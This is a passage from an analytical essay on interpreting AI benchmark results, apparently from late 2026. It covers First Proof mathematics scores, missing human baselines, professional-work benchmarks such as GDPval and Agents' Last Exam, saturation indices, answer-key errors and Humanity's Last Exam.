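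*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round, which the organisers ran themselves. Mathematicians in ten fields contributed problems with unpublished proofs of at most eight pages. Several leading models had failed all ten problems in preliminary tests, so the set was harder for AI than a random sample would have been. Four systems then had 24 hours and one uninterrupted run, with no human help.

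Thirty experts graded the anonymised proofs, with two or three for each. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, meaning corrections so routine that a referee wouldn't need to see them. The editors' verdicts give these totals:

| System | Problems passed, out of 10 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 5 | $4,799 |
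| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 | $1,014 |
| At least one of the four | 7 | $9,116 |

The last row is a best-of-four score that no single system earned. A mathematician could have got all seven passes from ProofCouncil and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone, but only by working out which of their proofs were sound. Across the four systems, 17 of the 39 proofs passed. Telling good proofs from bad can take expertise. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro claimed a complete proof of a problem in probability, and Abouzaid and colleagues say a non-expert would have had trouble isolating the mistake in it.

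ProofCouncil returned nothing for Problem 6 after repeated errors from the OpenAI service it relied on, which left 39 proofs instead of 40. Its score is 6 out of 10 if the crash counts as a failure and 6 out of 9 if it doesn't. Abouzaid and colleagues think it plausible that ProofCouncil would have solved the problem, since it did at least as well as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on the other nine. ChatGPT's flawless proof of Problem 6 came from a separate retry. The Princeton team also reported faults that corrupted parts of Momus's run, so that single run may understate what Momus could do.

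The missing result has since led to two versions of the score. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* gave the best system "six or seven". In October, First Proof (2026) announced that ProofCouncil had solved 9 of 10 new problems, two more than before, which implies a score of seven in June. With only ten problems, chance matters more than this discrepancy. If the ten are treated as a sample of similar problems, the 95% interval for a score of 6 out of 10 runs from 31% to 83%.

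The October round also included a real case of selective prediction. First Proof had introduced negative marks to encourage systems to give no answer instead of a wrong one. If a correct proof earns 1, a wrong one −1 and a blank 0, then answering with a probability p of being right is worth

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

on average. A system should therefore answer only when it is more likely right than wrong. Siege, an entry from Anthropic built on Claude Opus 5.5, submitted proofs of five problems and declined the other five. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), three of its proofs were correct. Siege therefore scored 60% on the problems it answered and 30% on the full set, where GPT-6 Astra scored 70%. Both of Siege's percentages are useful, since a mathematician who has to check every proof gains something from the five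 that it didn't submit.

### Missing human failures

No human took the test in the June round, although news reports treated it as a contest between AI and people. Husain (2026), in *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won*, concluded that "the humans are still winning". Every problem was on the list because a mathematician had already solved it, so the contributors' success rate was 100% by design. Problems they had tried and failed to solve were never eligible.

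The contributors also had more time. The two who contributed Problem 6 worked on it for four or five months in total, although Problem 7 took only a few hours. A human baseline would require other mathematicians to attempt all ten problems, in ten different fields, under the same 24-hour limit. They would probably solve very few. OpenAI offered a more realistic comparison for the February problems, suggesting that a university department with the right specialists could conceivably solve many of them in a week.

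A filter on human results can also distort measurements of time, such as METR's averages of successful attempts. Suppose five programmers try a task. Three finish it, in two, three and four hours, and two give up after five hours. The successful attempts average three hours. But the other two show that the task can take more than five, and ignoring them makes it look shorter than it is. If programmers have the same chance of finishing in every hour they work, the best estimate is the total time worked divided by the number who finished:

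(2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 5) / 3 = 6.3 hours

An AI that completes the task then deserves credit for a six-hour job instead of a three-hour one, which is why AI time horizons rose by 28 to 47% in ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis.

The correction could be too large if people gave up because they were bored or had a software problem, which is roughly METR's reason for leaving those failures out. Other uncertainties are larger. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as big as the usual difference between one person's time and another's would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time was much steadier, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR may also have given its harder tasks to stronger programmers, which could affect the doubling time too, but this hasn't been tested.

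*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses the human failures differently. It measures how long a task can be before an AI becomes less reliable than people, rather than before the AI fails half the time. People also fail more often as tasks get longer, so an AI can be ahead of them while succeeding less than half the time. On this measure the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. The result depends heavily on why people failed the long tasks, since someone who is paid to try but loses interest after a few hours will make the AI look better.

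Some results are missing because people refuse to take part. METR had found that experienced developers took about 20% longer on tasks when they used the AI tools of early 2025. It began a new study that August, and *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why the researchers don't trust its data. The study required developers to do some tasks without AI, and a growing number declined to join for that reason. Those developers may well be the ones whom AI helps most, so the researchers think their absence probably made the measured speedup too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part.

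## Comparing tests of professional work with the whole job

Even a score that counts every failure covers only the tasks in the test, and most jobs include many others. Several recent benchmarks use work that people do for a living, such as legal briefs, sales quotes and product animations. These tasks are much closer to real jobs than exam questions are, so readers can easily mistake the scores for measures of whole professions.

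### Breaking a job into tasks

Readers can check a claim about a job in four steps:

1. List the tasks that make up the job. O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor, does this for hundreds of occupations.
2. Mark the tasks that the test includes.
3. Next to each marked task, note what the test removed. Common omissions are contact with clients, missing information that the worker has to find, projects that run for weeks, and background knowledge that colleagues share.
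4. Estimate how much of the job's working time remains.

O*NET lists 22 tasks for lawyers. *A benchmark map of the US economy*, by Mercor, a company that sells data for training and testing AI, quotes six of them. The table below compares those six with an imaginary test in which an AI receives a prompt and a folder of documents and has to write a legal brief.

| A lawyer's task | In the test? | What the test removes |
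|---|---|---|
| Draft and review legal documents | Yes | The client's reactions to earlier drafts |
| Interpret laws and rulings | Partly | Working out which legal question the client has |
| Analyse the probable outcomes of cases | Partly | Facts that nobody put in the folder |
| Advise clients on transactions and liability | No | The whole task |
| Present evidence in court | No | The whole task |
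| Supervise legal assistants | No | The whole task |

Coverage then depends on both the tasks and the form in which they arrive:

c = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here wₖ is the share of working hours spent on task k, and rₖ is the share of those hours in which the task takes the same form as in the test. Suppose a lawyer spends 30% of working hours drafting and 20% interpreting the law. If half the drafting and 40% of the interpreting arrive as fully specified assignments, coverage is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 23%. Counting all the hours spent on both tasks would give 50%. Few law firms could supply exact values for rₖ, but a rough guess is better than assuming that it is always 1.

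### GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, compares three benchmarks of paid digital work. Each has a name or description that suggests it covers professional work in general, but the best scores in February 2026 ranged from 4% on one benchmark to 74% on another.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
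|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | Mercor |
| Number of tasks | 1,320 | 240 | 480 |
| Kind of work | 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | Mostly design, video and other multimedia | Investment banking, consulting and corporate law |
| Source of the tasks | Experts devised them | Freelancers had completed them for clients | Experts devised them, then made them harder for AI |
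| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours | 2 hours |
| Information supplied | Only what the task needs | Only what the task needs | Much more than the task needs |
| Grading | Experts compare the AI's work with a person's | Experts compare the AI's work with a person's | An AI checks the work against a list of criteria |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% | 30% |

Each developer's way of finding tasks favoured some kinds of work. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) explains that the company started with the nine industries that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). Within each industry, it chose the occupations with the largest total pay among those in which at least 60% of tasks were not physical. Registered nurses qualified, and a nursing task in GDPval might be to write a care plan. Under this rule, up to 40% of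 an occupation's tasks can be physical, and GDPval tests none of those.

The Remote Labor Index uses real projects from the freelancing platform Upwork, but only those whose results graders could judge by looking or listening. This is why it has so much multimedia work. One project required a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features, and the freelancer reported spending 60 hours on it. For APEX-Agents, language models helped revise the tasks to make them harder for models. Brand and Burnham think it is unclear how much this made the tasks unrepresentative.

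The three scores also don't all measure the same thing. GDPval's 74% is the share of comparisons in which experts preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work (60%) or called a tie (14%). If the AI and the professionals were equally good and 14% of comparisons were ties, the AI would win 43%, so parity would be a score of 57% rather than 50%. GPT-5.2 Pro was well above that. The 4% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored on the Remote Labor Index is also a share of cases in which the AI's work was at least as good as a person's. The same model's 30% on APEX-Agents is a score against criteria, with no comparison to people.

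Most of the difference between 74% and 4% comes from the sample of tasks and the conditions, and very little from the choice of model. In a separate version of GDPval run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, Opus 4.6 scored well ahead of another version of GPT-5.2, and Brand and Burnham infer that Opus 4.6 might have scored above 74%. The same model could therefore have supported both a headline that AI surpasses professionals and one that AI fails 96% of freelance projects.

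Task length doesn't fully explain the scores. The tasks in APEX-Agents take people the least time, but the AI scored much lower on them than on the tasks in GDPval. The APEX-Agents folders contain duplicates and files from unrelated projects, and the AI has to work out which files matter. The tasks were also deliberately made harder and graded differently, which probably contributed to the gap too.

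The way tasks are weighted can matter as much as the sample. Imagine a studio with equal numbers of jobs like GDPval's and jobs like the Remote Labor Index's. At the February scores, AI would do (74% + 4%) / 2 = 39% of the jobs at least as well as a person. But the second kind takes 29 hours and the first only seven. Weighted by human hours, the figure is

(7 × 74% + 29 × 4%) / 36 = 17.6%

A studio needs the 39% to estimate how many orders it could hand over, and something closer to the 17.6% to plan its staffing.

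In all three benchmarks, the AI receives one prompt, works alone and submits its results, with no chance to ask what the client meant or to revise a draft. OpenAI acknowledges this, noting that a lawyer may have to talk to a client before deciding that a brief is the right thing to write. It also says that its estimate of models working about 100 times faster and more cheaply than experts covers only the model's running time and fees, not the time people spend supervising the model, correcting its work and fitting it into the business.

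Brand and Burnham expect scores on these benchmarks to track how useful AI really is. But they think near-perfect scores would mean that professionals delegate more and spend more of their time planning and checking, as programmers already do, not that whole jobs had been automated. That seems a fair reading, because the tests are made up of isolated assignments.

GDPval was already the closest of the three to saturation. OpenAI reported no GDPval result when it launched the much stronger GPT-6 Astra later in 2026, according to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes. Any quotation of the February figures should therefore include their date.

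### Whether poor tools held the AI back

A defender of the AI could reply that the 4% figure is due more to the software around the model than to the model itself. An AI agent works inside a program, often called a harness or scaffold, that lets it open files, run commands and see the results. Brand and Burnham think all three benchmarks may have understated what the models could do because of the harnesses they used.

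Their case is strongest for the Remote Labor Index. Its first tests allowed the models only an hour in total for projects that take people days, and provided little of the relevant software. One harness ran on Linux, where Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't work, so models had to use weaker substitutes. Another relied on a separate AI model to generate video, so the agent under test lost marks if that model garbled the text in a product advertisement. In APEX-Agents, models had to manage 79 tools, many of which repackaged standard programming tools that the models could probably have used better in their original form.

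The Remote Labor Index later added software and extended the time limit considerably. Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 4% under these better conditions. The original tools were poor, but fixing their most obvious faults left the best score close to zero.

In other tests, the harness has made a large difference. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 in the standard setup and 99.9% in another, according to EconoTimes. On a University of California, Berkeley benchmark of professional tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 7.2% of tasks in one harness and 20.5% in another.

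Whether failures caused by the harness should count against the AI depends on the claim. A business that buys an agent gets the model and its tools together, and it can't use a video with garbled text, whichever part caused the error. But a claim about what a model is capable of should be based on tests with the best tools that testers can reasonably provide, since the human freelancers used the software of their choice.

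### The Berkeley result and its headlines

In July 2026, news sites reported that the best AI agents had failed most of a new test of real work. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) and The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (2026) both referred to research from Berkeley. 林's Chinese-language report *AI模型職場任務實測失靈 頂尖技術通過率僅24%* (2026) identified the test as Agents' Last Exam.

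*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,490 tasks in 55 fields of digital work. More than 250 professionals helped to build it, contributing projects that had taken them days or weeks. The benchmark's developers find tasks from 16 of those fields in GDPval and 14 in the Remote Labor Index. Programs check most of the results, for example by comparing a spreadsheet or a 3D shape with the expert's version.

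The headline figure of 24% belongs to GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex harness. It covers the public part of the benchmark, which has three tiers:

| Tier | Tasks | Full passes | Average score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | 38.1% | 64.7% |
| Full-Spectrum | 55 | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Last-Exam | 38 | 0.0% | 11.2% |

The performance of current AI helped define the tiers. Near-Term tasks are ones that leading agents can partly complete, while most agents pass none of the Last-Exam tasks. The overall score of 24% therefore depends on how many of the hardest tasks the developers included. Without the Last-Exam tier, the score would be about 31%. The Full-Spectrum tier is the most suitable for claims about digital work in general because it has at least one task from every field, although a single task can't represent a field such as law very well.

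An agent passes a task only if it earns full credit, so it could fail with most of the work done. That may be the right standard for a machine part that has to fit, but a manager might accept a report that needs ten minutes of correction.

The phrase "far from human level" implies a comparison with people, but the paper's main results compare AI systems only with each other. The experts had finished their projects before submitting them, so their success rate is 100% by design, as it was for the mathematicians in First Proof. Another engineer or accountant might also fail many of the tasks if given the same files and the AI's five-hour limit. The AI systems did score low, but we don't know how far they fall below human level.

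Agents' Last Exam shows more cleanly how much the choice of tasks matters, because the same system can be compared on two benchmarks. Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, an established set of tasks that agents perform by typing commands. It passed 23.3% of the 105 tasks in Agents' Last Exam that agents can attempt in a similar way. Sun and colleagues also sorted the failures of an agent running Claude Opus 4.7. About three quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach, often because the agent wrote an improvised script instead of using the profession's software.

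The July scores are already out of date. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists Agents' Last Exam among the benchmarks on which the model set a new record. PYMNTS's headline therefore describes mid-2026 systems and does not indicate how long people will stay ahead.

### Putting missing information back

Two benchmarks from the autumn of 2026 include the current generation of models. One of them, *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026), has 130 tasks in healthcare and finance that begin with a brief request. The AI must work out what the request calls for, which documents matter and whether the request rests on a mistake, a part of the job that GDPval left out. Professionals would need an estimated 13.6 hours for the average healthcare task and 16.6 for the average finance task.

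Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 24.7% of its healthcare attempts and 23.9% of its finance attempts. The median pass rates across the 30 model configurations were 0.6% in healthcare and 2.5% in finance. Some agents accepted a premise that the records contradicted, or carried a wrong number through an otherwise consistent analysis. A test that supplies only correct and relevant information can't detect either failure.

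However, an attempt passes only if it meets every criterion for its task, and a healthcare task typically has 47 or 48. If an agent met each of 47 criteria 97% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass 0.97⁴⁷ = 24% of its attempts. An agent that passes only a quarter of its attempts may therefore make very few errors in each. A single error may be trivial in a slide deck but is too many in a dosage calculation.

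Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) deliberately left government and real estate out of the other benchmark, GDPx. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, they argue that choosing fields by their share of GDP is a mistake and that expensive models will matter most in fields such as chip design, finance and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra led in late November with 19.3%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 16.4%. The best score had been 12% only weeks earlier.

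This is a defensible target distribution for an investor who wants to follow the leading models, but the 19.3% does not estimate how much professional work AI can do. The figure also includes tasks that the models' safety systems blocked. Kan and colleagues publish a second ranking without the three fields where this happens, and accept that either ranking could be called correct. A blocked task is a failure for a biologist who needs the work done, but we can't tell from it whether the model could have done the task.

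Other developers select their tasks directly by how badly AI performs. *OccuBench* (2026) covers 100 professional scenarios in 65 specialised fields. Its developers removed tasks that AI agents solved either every time or never, and kept each remaining task at the difficulty level with the lowest success rate. The resulting 382 tasks are useful for comparing models but are a poor sample of a working day, because much of a working day is work that AI can do easily.

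### Two maps of the American job market

Two groups have matched benchmark tasks to O*NET to find out which jobs existing benchmarks cover. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues published the first study, *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, in March 2026. They collected 43 benchmarks with 72,342 tasks in all, sampled about 10,000 of the tasks and had a language model match each one to the kinds of work and skills it involved. Two people checked 90 of the matches and agreed with the model about nine times in ten.

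Computing and mathematics dominate the benchmarks but account for only 7.6% of American jobs. Management makes up 1.4% of the benchmark examples and legal work 0.3%, although 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital. The benchmarks also concentrate on two skills, finding information and using computers, and largely ignore dealing with other people, which is part of nearly every job. Wang and colleagues suspect that developers choose fields in which they can easily write instructions and check answers.

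Mercor's map, from October 2026, uses 29 benchmarks and a stricter definition of coverage:

| | Wang and colleagues | Mercor |
|---|---|---|
| A category counts as covered if | At least one benchmark example matches it | At least five benchmark prompts match it |
| Share of job families covered | 56.5% | 16 of 22 (73%) have at least one covered occupation |
| Share of occupations covered | Not given | 208 of 923 (22.5%) |
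| Share of tasks covered | Not given | 924 of 18,797 (4.9%) |

Wang and colleagues report 56.5% coverage of their classification of work but don't say at which level. The figure equals 13 of the classification's 23 job families, and each benchmark's own score is also a multiple of 1/23, so it evidently counts whole families. By that measure, a single task for a budget analyst could count as covering all of business and finance. Mercor's figures fall from 73% of families to 4.9% of tasks as the categories become narrower, and a report could call either one "coverage".

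Legal work shows the same effect. Very few of the examples in Wang and colleagues' collection come from legal work, yet Mercor counts five of the seven legal occupations as covered. There are few legal occupations, and each needs only one covered task to count. Mercor adds that benchmarks cover lawyers' work heavily but barely cover the work of legal secretaries and court clerks, who are just as exposed to AI.

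Mercor also estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks that benchmarks cover little or not at all. Even if AI exactly matched humans on every covered task, the gap between them across all work could be anywhere from −90 to +90 points out of 100. The estimate is useful mainly as a warning against treating a sum of benchmark scores as a measure of the economy.

Mercor has a commercial interest in this finding, because companies that want to fill the gaps may buy its data. It also included its own APEX benchmarks in the map. But it discloses several reasons why the true share of hours without coverage is probably below 90%. Its list of 29 benchmarks is incomplete, excludes those on which AI already scores near the maximum, and limits the number from each job family. Wang and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, found a similar concentration on computing, but the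 90% figure comes only from Mercor.

### Twelve accountants and four tasks

*Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports a Mercor experiment with a human baseline, which most tests of professional work lack. Mercor hired 12 licensed accountants, with an average of about five and a half years' experience, to work without AI on simplified versions of four tasks from its accounting benchmark. Each task simulated a month-end close, in which an accountant settles a company's books for the month. The accountants had to find the right numbers in the company's files, do the calculations and produce a table of results.

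The accountants averaged about 37%, with individual scores from 0% to roughly 90%. Most of their attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and finished each within ten minutes. It cost $0.21 for each criterion it met, compared with $10.35 for the accountants. Eighteen months earlier, the best models had scored below the accountants' average.

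The title continues with "AI Now Outperforms Junior Accountants", but in the text Barton limits the result to medium-length, well-defined tasks and denies that it makes accountants replaceable. The tasks tested attention to detail, searching through files and following instructions closely, which Barton describes as exactly the skills models are best at. They did not test communicating with clients or asking the right questions. The accountants also worked without the colleagues and previous knowledge of the company that would normally give them an advantage. They were licensed and had over five years' experience, so calling them "junior" is debatable.

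The low human scores partly reflect the way the tasks came about. Mercor's experts had originally designed them to defeat AI models, adding requirements that were realistic but easy to overlook. Many of the numbers depended on earlier ones, so a single oversight could spoil most of the table. Suppose a task has n steps, a person gets each one right with probability p, and each result is correct only if all the previous steps were too. The average score is then

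(p + p² + … + pⁿ) / n

If a mistake in a ten-step task makes every later step wrong, someone who gets each step right 80% of the time averages 36%. At 90% per step the average is 59%, and at 99% it is 95%. Slightly more careful work can therefore score much higher. In ordinary work, a colleague would often spot the first mistake before it affected later steps. The people who wrote the tasks expected something like this, predicting 30% for a junior accountant and 55% for one in mid-career.

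These tasks began as a case of adversarial selection, which normally makes AI look weaker. Experts added hidden requirements to trip up one generation of models, but each requirement also took human readers time and attention. The next generation of models learned to handle the requirements and people did not, so the tasks came to favour AI. When a benchmark is described as "hard for AI", it therefore matters which models its developers had in mind. The same tasks may understate the abilities of the models they were built to defeat and, a year later, overstate how well newer models compare with people.

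Barton argues that this change is reasonable, since the most valuable uses of AI may be ones that no person could manage. Cars, for example, are useful because they can go 60 miles an hour, which no person can run. This is a good argument for building such tests, but a weaker one for reporting the results as a contest with accountants, who would normally divide up a task of that size or take longer over it.

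The experiment still supports a strong claim about one part of an accountant's job, closing the books. If the 20 attempts were independent, a perfect record rules out, with 95% confidence, a success rate below 86% on these tasks. Accountants close the books every month, so a model that does it accurately in ten minutes could save them a great deal of time.

### Tasks that need judgement

METR's November 2026 update compared tasks that have checkable answers with tasks that call for judgement. Time horizons on the checkable tasks have kept doubling about every 3.6 months, according to the figures Faisal cites.

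People remained ahead on the judgement tasks, which included scoring philosophical arguments and designing AI evaluations. METR's staff had found nothing useful in the models' evaluation designs. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar. These accounts are hard to reconcile, unless a design could meet METR's minimum standard and still not be one that its staff would use. Either way, models improved on the task within a year.

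A plausible reason for the gap is that training and testing tend to favor the same tasks. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens the approaches that succeed. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check each attempt, and less well for choosing a research direction, where success may take months to become clear. Benchmark developers also prefer answers that a computer can check. The tasks that are easiest to put in a test are therefore often the ones on which training has helped the most, and the gap formula predicts an inflated result in that case.

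Kinniment and colleagues add in the title of their update that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Matt Putz, a contributor to the update, expects trends on tasks without checkable answers to remain hard to establish, according to Newsroom America. Judgement tasks need expert graders, who are slow and may disagree, so there will probably be fewer such tasks than programming problems.

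OpenAI also reported in November that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original set. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates of the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. Estimates on METR's scale were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The METR-scale estimates were converted from scores on a general index of AI ability, not measured directly, and the companies may also define success differently. A factor of 33 is too large to dismiss on those grounds, but it would be unwise to treat it as a conversion rate.

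An employer can avoid much of this uncertainty by testing AI on its own work. Epoch AI did so with six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two leaders on its general index. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. That result applies to one research organisation's work, and an accounting firm that ran the same experiment on its month-end closes might well reach the opposite conclusion.

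## Interpreting a benchmark on which scores have reached the ceiling

Claude Opus 5 had a perfect record on Mercor's four accounting tasks. A better model could only equal it, so those tasks can no longer show which of two strong systems is the better accountant. A benchmark is saturated when this happens across the leading systems. Researchers have sometimes concluded from such scores that AI has "solved" the ability named in the benchmark's title, which is usually much broader than the tasks in it.

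### What a saturated benchmark shows

A near-perfect score is good evidence that a system can do the tasks in the benchmark, provided that the answer key is right and the system has not memorised it. For example, *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) puts current methods at about 99.87% accuracy on MNIST, an old collection of handwritten digits, or roughly 13 mistakes on the 10,000 test images. A bank could reasonably trust such a method to read single, neatly separated digits, but it would need another test to find out whether the method can read a cheque on which someone has crossed out one amount and squeezed in another.

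As the gap formula implies, even a perfect score leaves the system's performance on the excluded tasks unknown. Scores on other benchmarks can reduce that uncertainty. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) points out that benchmark scores are highly correlated, even across fields that seem unrelated, so a model that leads on one benchmark usually does well on others. This may be because AI companies are improving each field separately, or because the models have something like general ability. If companies are improving each field separately, the correlation could fail to hold for work that nobody trains or tests models to do. In either case, the correlation concerns how models compare with each other, so a model can lead all its rivals on a neighbouring task and still be worse at it than people.

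Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measure saturation by comparing the best score on a benchmark, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the difference. The index S is near 1 when the top five scores are too close to tell apart. The researchers studied 60 text benchmarks and found that 29 had an S of 0.7 or higher, which they call high or very high saturation.

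This definition doesn't depend on human performance. Models can score above the human baseline and still differ measurably from each other, or they can have similar scores well below it. Akhtar and colleagues call the second case stagnation. The index alone can't distinguish stagnation from saturation, so some of the 29 benchmarks may not be near their ceilings.

The count of 29 also depends on an unusual way of calculating the error. The researchers treat a benchmark of n questions as if it had only √n, to stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results. Suppose the best model scores 92% on 10,000 questions and the fifth best scores 90%. Treated as 100 questions, the benchmark has an index of 0.78. With all 10,000 counted, the index is practically zero, because the two-point difference is much larger than the error. When Akhtar and colleagues counted every question, the order of the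 benchmarks changed little, but only 18% stayed in the same saturation category. Their ranking of benchmarks is therefore more reliable than their finding that nearly half are saturated.

Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated, though the trend was not statistically significant. Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions.

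### Wrong answers in the answer key

Some benchmarks reach their ceiling well below 100%. If a share e of the answers in the key is wrong, someone who answers every question correctly scores about 1 − e. On yes-or-no questions, a person who is right with probability a scores

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

because a wrong answer earns a mark whenever the key is wrong too. If 5% of the key is wrong, a person who is right 95% of the time scores 90.5%, and a perfect reader scores 95%. A program that scores 97% must have agreed with some of the wrong answers. It can learn to do so if its training examples came from the same workers who wrote the key and made the same kinds of mistake. The program would then look better than a person who had made no mistakes at all.

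Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems in 40 of their 60 benchmarks, a broad category that includes wrong answers, ambiguous questions and test material that had leaked into training data. Programming benchmarks use automatic checks as the answer key. OpenAI reported that many of the tasks models often failed on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, had checks that rejected working solutions.

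Errors in the answer key can also hide a system's failures, because people may assume that a model scoring 95% missed only faulty questions. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* by revising examples from 15 popular benchmarks to remove errors and ambiguity. Leading models still failed on simple tasks, including elementary-school maths problems. Those models are now old, but someone still has to read the questions a model got wrong before deciding whether the model or the key is at fault.

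### "Superhuman" reading comprehension

Tests of reading and language understanding were among the first to produce widespread claims that AI had outperformed people. In SQuAD (2016), a system must find the words in a Wikipedia paragraph that answer a question. GLUE (2018) combined several tests of language understanding, and systems saturated it so quickly that its developers replaced it with *SuperGLUE* the next year. By 2023, the human baseline ranked 8th on the SuperGLUE leaderboard, 23rd on GLUE's and 30th on SQuAD 2.0's, a later version of SQuAD that includes some unanswerable questions.

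Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) audited the SuperGLUE results in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* The best systems had beaten the human baseline on six of the ten tasks. But the systems had answered the full test sets, while on almost every task the people had answered only a sample. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the human score of 89.0% came from 100 questions, or 3% of the test. The best BoolQ score among the five leading systems was 92.4%, which falls within the 95% confidence interval for the human score (81% to 94%), so people might well have equalled that system on the full test.

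Other human scores were low for reasons that had little to do with reading ability. Workers on one task earned an average of $3.60 an hour. On the first version of SQuAD, the human score measured how closely one worker's answer matched the others', so a worker who highlighted a slightly longer phrase could lose credit.

Some of the answers in the key are wrong. According to one BoolQ passage, shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo. The question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, and the official answer is yes, so a careful reader who answers no loses a mark.

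Declerck and colleagues also describe programs that scored well without doing the reading that the tests were meant to require. In one type of test, the program must judge whether a second sentence follows from a first. Some programs did surprisingly well without seeing the first sentence, because the crowd workers who wrote the contradictions had often used negative words. On a different benchmark, a question-answering program's accuracy fell from 76% to below 2% when neither the question nor the answer had appeared in its training data.

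The audit concludes that there was no real evidence that language models were superhuman, and no basis for claiming the opposite. Both conclusions seem right for 2023. It leaves open whether current models read better than most people. Answering that would take a new comparison with a reliable answer key and motivated human readers.

### Humanity's Last Exam

By early 2025, leading models scored above 90% on MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test of academic subjects. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), these high scores limited what researchers could learn about the best models. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI responded with Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts. The tasks include translating the ancient Palmyrene script on a Roman tombstone and stating how many paired tendons a particular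 bone supports in a hummingbird.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a clear case of adversarial selection. Contributors had to try each question on leading AI models, and the organisers rejected questions that the models could answer. Scale AI counts more than 70,000 trial questions, of which human experts reviewed 13,000. OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0% on the finished exam. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores were partly by design.

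Including the rejected questions would have produced a much higher score. If a model could answer half of the other 57,000 and 8% of the 13,000, it would score 42% on the whole pool. The true figure is unknown, and some of the 70,000 were probably rewordings of the same question. Even the whole pool would have been harder than a fair test of general knowledge, since the contributors were trying to write questions the models would get wrong. The 8% shows that experts could still find such questions, but it provides almost no information about how much AI knew.

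Adversarial selection can also distort the ranking of models. Suppose two models each answer half of a large pool of questions correctly, independently of each other. If the organisers keep only the questions that the first model fails, the first will score 0% and the second 50%, although they are equally good. Real models tend to fail on the same questions, so the distortion is usually much smaller, but it still puts the models used to select the questions at a disadvantage against later ones.

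Scores rose quickly. The January 2026 figures below come from the University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026), and the latest figures come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | o1 | 8.0% |
| January 2026 | GPT-5 | 25.3% |
| January 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 38.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, with tools | 74.2% |

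The last score isn't strictly comparable with the others, because tools can help a model find or calculate answers. It also doesn't mean Claude Fable 5.2 is nine times as knowledgeable as o1. Lizka (2026) explains in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* that most benchmarks are a "grab-bag of tasks" whose scores have no natural unit. A ten-point rise might reflect a broad improvement or one new skill that let the model answer a group of similar questions. Mathematics makes up 41% of HLE, so a model that answered only the mathematics questions, all correctly, would have beaten Gemini's score.

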